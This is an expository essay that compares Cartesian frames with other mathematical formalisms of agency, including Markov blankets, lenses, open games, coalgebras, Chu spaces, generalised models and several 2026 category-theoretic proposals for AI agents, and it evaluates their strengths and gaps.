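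Blankets have two problems of their own. First, if the variables are fixed regions of space and time, no set of them can follow a grasshopper that might jump either way. Critch's definition can avoid this, because his V, A, P and E are features of the world's state and need not be places. Second, infiltration depends on which histories are likely. If it never rains, even a robot that would leak badly in the rain has no infiltration, because weather that never varies carries no information. A frame doesn't have this problem, because it lists what could happen. One could repair the measure by considering interventions on the weather, but that would again use Pearl's theory of causality.

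*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) also splits the world into inside, boundary and outside, and uses a small simulated world to test what makes the inside an agent. One test checks whether a coarse description picks out stable objects. Tsiokos starts from a coarse label, randomises the hidden details, runs the simulation for a few steps and notes the most common resulting label. If doing this twice always gives the same label as doing it once, the labels behave like objects. With a horizon of two steps, every label failed when the system could not repair itself and passed when it could. This check is useful because a Cartesian frame can use any coarse description, however unstable.

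Tsiokos also warns against drawing the boundary in the wrong place. A signal that follows a fixed external schedule gives the system one bit of apparent control if we mistake it for the system's own choice, and none if we model it correctly. In a frame, this mistake amounts to treating columns as rows. We can detect it in the simulation because we know how we built the world, but neither the matrix nor its category contains that information.

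### The five demands together

Cartesian frames do better than other formalisms mainly at comparing agents with different options and circumstances. On most other requirements, at least one other formalism does as well or better, though it usually needs more information in advance.

| | Several carvings | Subagents | Levels of description | Time | Comparing two splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input–output model | one for each listed agent, or for each place to put a processing step | listed agents, or an agent with fewer policies | homomorphisms, with guarantees about optimal policies | assumed | shows when two problems are the same, but has no general order of strength |
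| Causal diagrams | one for each choice of decision nodes | groups of decision nodes | difficult within one diagram, possible between two | derived from data, if the variables are given | adding or removing arrows |
| Normal-form games | one for each group of players | groups of players, without spurious environments | relabelling the outcomes | partly derived from the table | no standard map between different games |
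| Markov blankets | one for each choice of variables | smaller boundaries inside larger ones | any variables, but they may be unstable | assumed | comparing how much information leaks |
| Cartesian frames | any frame over the same worlds | team members and commitments | functors, without guarantees about best acts | partly derived from the matrix | morphisms |

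## Would another category-theoretic setting have suited agency better?

Choosing category theory leaves open which category to use. Garrabrant used tables of worlds as his objects and the standard maps for Chu spaces. The same tables form other categories if we choose different maps, and other researchers describe agents with different objects. Most of these researchers use category theory to build large systems out of small ones, whereas Garrabrant wanted to divide up one world.

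### Building systems from parts

A theory of systems is **compositional** if we can work out what a whole does from descriptions of its parts and how they connect. For example, an engineer can work out what a circuit does from its components and wiring. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, a post for the Topos Institute, which researches applied category theory, davidad and Lynch (2023) give compositionality as the main reason to use category theory. Models of a pandemic or a power grid combine parts from several sciences, and these parts may be continuous or discrete, random or deterministic. Davidad and Lynch hope to define each kind of system separately and use functors to translate one kind into another.

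A framework like this must define what a system is, how to compare two systems and how to compose them. Cartesian frames define all three, but composition is their weak point because the tensor can add spurious environments, as it did for the lamp. A wiring diagram avoids this problem because it records which output feeds which input.

Frames leave the connections out because Garrabrant started with a whole world, whose parts are already connected, and asked how to divide it. The usual argument for category theory therefore gives his choice little support, and he did not rely on it.

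### The case made to AI safety researchers

In May 2021, Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and the mathematician David Spivak organised a three-week online summit for AI safety researchers and category theorists. Hirsh, its official recorder, set out the case for it in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. Concepts such as agency, control and intelligence are central to AI safety, but nobody has a good mathematical account of them. Category theory has helped with structures that numbers and other simple measures describe badly, because it studies an object through its relations to others. This argument supports looking for definitions based on such relations, but it does not favour any particular category.

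Hirsh, a category theorist, also noted that in many conversations a safety researcher posed a problem and a category theorist responded by questioning the concept in it. When one researcher spoke of controlling AI, the category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but rarely heard them offer tools, and understood why this might frustrate people working on urgent problems.

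For Cartesian frames, duality raises the question of whether a thermostat is the agent or the environment. Transposing the matrix swaps the two descriptions, and nothing in Chu(W) favours either. The formalism makes the question precise but doesn't give safety researchers an answer.

Hirsh defends the category theorists by pointing out that mathematicians have often escaped paradoxes by giving up a universal assumption and adding structure. For instance, after Russell's paradox showed that not every description defines a set, set theorists laid down rules for building new sets from old ones. Hirsh's first example from the summit is Garrabrant's talk on finite factored sets, a theory that gives up Pearl's fixed list of variables and makes the division into variables part of the structure. This is a good example, but Garrabrant developed the theory with ordinary sets, so it supports the general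 strategy more than the use of category theory.

In their Topos Institute post, davidad and Lynch are more confident, calling category theory the only intellectual tradition mature and broad enough to have a chance at their problem. They don't compare it with other traditions, and their central technical claims are conjectures, including one that a single framework can cover both random dynamical systems and Pearl's causal diagrams. They add that the programme could be useful even if it produced no better solutions or theorems about these systems. If a model consists of 100,000 lines of loosely specified Python, nobody can check an approximation against it, because only the code determines what the model means. An exact definition would fix that, but any sufficiently expressive formal language could provide one.

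### Lenses and open games

Much of the categorical work on decisions uses lenses. A **lens** from a pair of sets (X, X′) to a pair (Y, Y′) consists of a forward map X → Y and a backward map X × Y′ → X′. The forward map turns an input into an output. The backward map takes the original input and the response to that output, and produces a value to pass further back.

Suppose a walker is caught in the rain two streets from home, and each street costs one point of comfort. The forward map takes the number of streets left and reduces it by one, or leaves the walker at home. The backward map takes the current position and the value of the next one, and subtracts a point if the walker is still outside. If we begin by guessing that every position has value zero, repeated passes correct the guess:

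| | two streets left | one street left | home |
|---|---|---|---|
| first guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after one pass | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| after two passes | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Further passes change nothing. The backward map must take both the current position and the returning value as inputs, because there is no penalty for being at home.

If the walker could also choose a route, each pass would keep the value of the best option. The result would be value iteration, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes how Jules Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto represent this algorithm with an optic, a generalisation of a lens, whose backward pass is the update. Their programme, categorical cybernetics, treats several other learning algorithms the same way, including Q-learning and actor-critic methods. It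 thus gives a single description of existing algorithms.

Any two lenses with matching ends can be joined end to end, because a lens does not have to satisfy an equation. Suppose the first lens has forward map p and backward map s, and the second has q and t. The combined lens sends x forward to q(p(x)). When z′ comes back, the combined lens returns s(x, t(p(x), z′)), so the second lens handles the response before the first does.

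An **open game**, a construction that Hedges developed with other researchers, describes a player by a set of strategies, a lens for each strategy, and a rule for which strategies are best in a given context. In the ultimatum game, the offer travels forward from the proposer to the responder, and the payoffs travel back. We can describe each player separately and then connect them. Lenses fit sequential interaction better than Chu morphisms, because a Chu morphism compares two finished tables and has no step at which one player's move reaches the other. But lenses take inputs, outputs and their order as given, and Garrabrant wanted to derive them.

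### What a lens-like map would do to frames

We could keep the frames and borrow only the lens's backward map. In a Chu morphism, the backward function h ignores the agent's choice. Suppose that it could depend on that choice, so that the condition became

a · h(a, f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

We could then pick a different column for every row. Such a map exists exactly when each row of the first frame contains all the worlds that appear in some row of the second. Equivalently, the second agent can ensure every set of worlds that the first can.

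Replacing Chu morphisms with lens-like maps would have one practical advantage. We could quickly test whether a lens-like map exists by comparing rows in pairs, whereas deciding whether a Chu morphism exists is NP-complete.

Switching to lens-like maps would also lose the most useful feature of Chu morphisms, which is that they distinguish C1 from the variant in which the weather responds to the umbrella. Lens-like maps would run in both directions between those two frames, since the frames' rows contain the same worlds. Chu morphisms don't, because the column h chooses can't depend on the agent's option. Lens-like maps would also break the symmetry between agent and environment, since h could depend on the agent's option while g still couldn't depend on the environment's. Chu's stricter maps are therefore the better choice for a theory about what an agent could have done.

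The lens-like version is closely related to Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica categories, which use a backward map that depends on the forward input and have an implication in place of the equation. De Paiva spoke about them at the 2021 summit. According to Hirsh's summary, she presented both Dialectica and Chu objects as models of problems and their answers.

### Interfaces and state machines

In a lens, every output has the same set of permitted inputs. Polynomial functors remove this restriction. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, 2026) treats an interface as a set of outputs, each with its own set of permitted inputs. The interface is written as a polynomial with one term for each output, so an output that accepts two inputs contributes y² and an output that accepts one contributes y.

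To describe the umbrella agent that sees the rain, we have to divide its day into steps. In the morning it waits and receives the weather, r or s, as input. It then carries the umbrella or leaves it, and the only input it can receive is the end of the day. The interface is y² + 2y, since the waiting output accepts two inputs and the outputs for carrying and leaving the umbrella accept one each.

An agent with this interface is a state machine, known in category theory as a **coalgebra**. It has a set of states and a function that gives each state an output, along with a next state for every permitted input. The policy u↔r, "umbrella if and only if it rains", needs three states:

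| State | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| morning | wait | "rainy" after r, "sunny" after s |
| rainy | u | morning |
| sunny | n | morning |

Changing the outputs of the last two states gives the other three policies of C2. To get the agent of C1, we let waiting accept only one input, so the weather can't affect the next state. Unlike a frame, this model includes seeing the rain in the interface and makes explicit that the weather arrives before the choice.

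As with the input–output model, we can make the policies the rows of a frame. For one day, the frame is C2. Over two days, the agent's first action can depend on one day's weather, which gives four ways to choose it, and its second can depend on two days' weather, which gives 16. The frame therefore has 64 rows and four columns. The three-state machine describes one of those rows, and it would also describe one row of the frame for a thousand days.

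The machine is compact because it is a single policy. The standard maps between coalgebras send each state to one with the same output and matching next states, so we can use them to show that two machines behave alike, but not that one agent has more options than another. To show that, we would have to compare sets of machines or their interfaces.

A map between interfaces sends outputs forward and inputs backward, and the backward part may depend on the output. When the allowed inputs are the same for every output, the map is a lens. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) also models dynamics with polynomial functors and coalgebras.

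Spivak's own contribution is to let the interface change, by replacing the fixed polynomial with a tree. Each node holds the current interface, and each pair of an output and an input leads to the next node. Chess works this way, because a move and a reply determine which moves are legal afterwards. In one of his biological examples, a stem cell with three receptors may turn into a neuron with one receptor, or die and have no outputs. We can treat the umbrella similarly. If carrying it leads to the input "the wind breaks it", the interface no longer offers u on later days.

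Spivak represents a changing interface as a tree, which is relevant to the problem of embedded agents, whose boundaries can be damaged by the world they act in. AIXI's boundary cannot change in this way. Spivak proves that the trees form a category with a tensor and an internal hom, and that this category includes the older fixed interfaces as trees that never change. But the modeller still has to supply the tree, including the interface at its root. The theory describes how a boundary changes after we have drawn it, so it doesn't answer Garrabrant's question of how many ways we could draw one.

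### A direct comparison from physics

Abramsky (2009), in *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems*, compared Chu spaces and coalgebras more than a decade before Cartesian frames. A physical system can be represented as a Chu space, a table that gives the probability of a "yes" answer to each yes-or-no question in each state of the system. Abramsky had first intended to use coalgebras but found them unsatisfactory. On his analysis, coalgebras lack the backward map that Chu spaces have, but they add an "extension in time".

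Two cats, each behind a door, can illustrate the difference. The only question is whether the cat is in, and we answer it by opening the door. One cat stays, and the other runs out as soon as the door opens. Both cats have the same table, which gives "yes" probability 1 if the cat is in and 0 if it is out. A coalgebra also records the state after a "yes", which is "in" for the first cat and "out" for the second. Abramsky defines a truncation functor that deletes this next state and leaves the Chu space. He proves that, for a fixed set of questions, Chu spaces correspond exactly to the coalgebras in which asking a question never changes the state.

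A Cartesian frame can represent the second cat if its worlds are whole histories, such as "in at first, out after the door opened". But the change over time is then part of a world's label, so morphisms can't use it.

Abramsky objected that coalgebras are too rigid. Once we merge states that behave alike, there is at most one map from one coalgebra to another. Physics requires more maps than that, because a system's symmetries are maps, and much of a theory's content lies in them. He had already shown that Chu morphisms between quantum systems capture their physical symmetries.

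Agency needs a category that allows multiple morphisms between two objects. The environments of Garrabrant's tensor are morphisms, so with at most one morphism between any two objects, a tensor built in the same way would give every team at most one environment. For example, a team of two people deciding whether to carry umbrellas could not have both rain and sun as possible environments.

Chu spaces and coalgebras can be combined, however. Abramsky gives each set of questions its own category of coalgebras and connects these categories through backward functions between the sets of questions. The combined category has both time and backward maps, and it includes Chu spaces of probabilities. This is the most promising route to a version of Cartesian frames with time built in. It would require deciding what the "next state" is when a possible world is already one complete way things could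 turn out, a decision that physics doesn't force on us.

### Generalised models

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, took a different approach to the same subject in 2021 and presented it at the summit alongside Cartesian frames. According to Hirsh's summary, he started from the idea that models leave a great deal undefined. A **generalised model** consists of features, the combinations of values they can take, and probabilities for some or all of those combinations. A map between two models is a relation, which can match one combination with several others or with none. It must not lose probability, so no set of combinations in either model may be more probable than the combinations it is matched with in the other.

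We can write a frame as a generalised model whose three features are the agent's option, the environment's option and the world. The permitted combinations are the triples (a, e, a · e), so C1 becomes four triples, one for each cell. A Chu morphism (g, h) becomes the relation that matches option a and environment h(f) in the first frame with option g(a) and environment f in the second. The morphism equation guarantees that matched triples contain the same world, and composing two morphisms corresponds to composing their relations. If we leave the probabilities out, the translation loses nothing except in degenerate cases where one side has no options.

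A Chu morphism compares what two agents could do. Maps of generalised models are more demanding because they also take into account what the agents are likely to do. The morphism from C1 to C2 matches the rows u and n with their namesakes but leaves u↔r and u↔s unmatched. These two rows are the extra options that seeing the sky gives the agent of C2. The morphism counts as a map of generalised models only if both rows have probability zero, so that the agent never uses them.

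The format also relaxes the assumptions that later made Garrabrant dissatisfied with frames. It doesn't require every agent option to be combined with every environment option, or each pair to determine a single world. If a predictor always anticipates a choice correctly, we leave out the combinations in which it is wrong. But the agent's option is now one feature among others, and control, observation and subagents would all need new definitions. Armstrong's setting is more flexible than Garrabrant's about what a model may contain, but its theory of agency is much less developed.

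### Proposals from 2026

Several works from 2026 offer categorical accounts of AI agents, mostly for the sake of compositionality. They differ a good deal in how much they prove.

Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, separates planning, in which a language model works out a sequence of tasks, from execution. The paper breaks a transformer, the kind of network behind such models, into basic operations such as embedding a word or taking an average, and arranges them in a partial order. Its theorems on coalgebras restate standard ones for these ordered collections, without proofs. By definition, a map f between two transformers must satisfy x ≤ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y). If f sent two operations to the same place, each would have to come before the other, so they would be one operation. Every map is therefore one-to-one and cannot merge several detailed steps into one coarse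 step, as comparing levels of description would require.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses polynomial functors to compare software agents with networks of genes. Both receive signals and produce outputs, so we can describe both as coalgebras. Banu notes that this common description does not make them equivalent. The result is modest, since the description also fits a thermostat.

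The more informative results concern particular wirings. In one, an action goes ahead only if a second check approves it. If each of two checks misses one error in ten and they fail independently, only one error in a hundred gets past both, but if they always fail together, one in ten still gets through. Banu's bounds on errors account for this correlation. The core of the calculation is ordinary probability. The categorical syntax adds a rule against connecting an output to an input of the wrong type. This rule can't guarantee that well-typed agents work well together. Banu treats whether they do as an empirical question and reports mostly favourable benchmarks and one negative case.

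The most ambitious programme comes from two working papers by de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib. In one, *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (2026), they describe an agent that builds its knowledge from reusable units called schemas. They divide the agent into a Mind, which works on internal representations, and a Body, which interfaces with the environment. They call the work a structural programme rather than a finished system, and the coupling between Body and Mind is still marked "to do".

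Their companion paper, *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026), aims to compare whole families of agents, such as reinforcement learners and AIXI. It describes each architecture in three layers: how its components connect, what it can do with knowledge, and what constrains it. For example, two doctors who both observe, decide, act and evaluate share the first layer, but they differ in the second if only one can split a known disease into two when the evidence calls for it.

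The main worked example is a simple reinforcement learner that stores a value for each action in each state. It satisfies the framework's compatibility condition, which requires that updating the agent's parameters have the same effect as updating its knowledge. This learner's parameters and knowledge are the same table, so the condition holds trivially. If we replace the table with a neural network, one adjustment to the weights usually changes many values at once, and the condition generally fails. The authors acknowledge this and leave a weaker condition to future work. For now, the strict definition excludes most modern reinforcement learners.

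An appendix lists 17 theorems and a corollary without proofs, and de los Riscos and colleagues name proving them as one of their first tasks. The statements vary in substance:

- The "Architectural Yoneda Principle", that a component is determined up to isomorphism by the maps into it, is an instance of a basic lemma that holds in every category. It is true, but it is not a discovery about cognition.
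- The theorem that AIXI cannot be split into independent modules assumes that AIXI chooses its actions by a "globally coupled" computation, which is close to the conclusion.
- Another theorem ranks architectures by power, with one below another if it embeds in it, and states that this is a partial order. For that to hold, two architectures that embed in each other must be equivalent. The corresponding claim about subagents is false, as Alice and her dessert team showed, so this one needs an argument.
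- The claim that some universal architecture contains all the others would be a substantial result if they could prove it.

The framework also does not yet describe the environment. The authors plan to add a category called World, whose objects would be triples (w, a, e) representing particular interactions between an agent and its environment. Garrabrant began with this layer, since each cell of a Cartesian frame gives a triple of the same kind.
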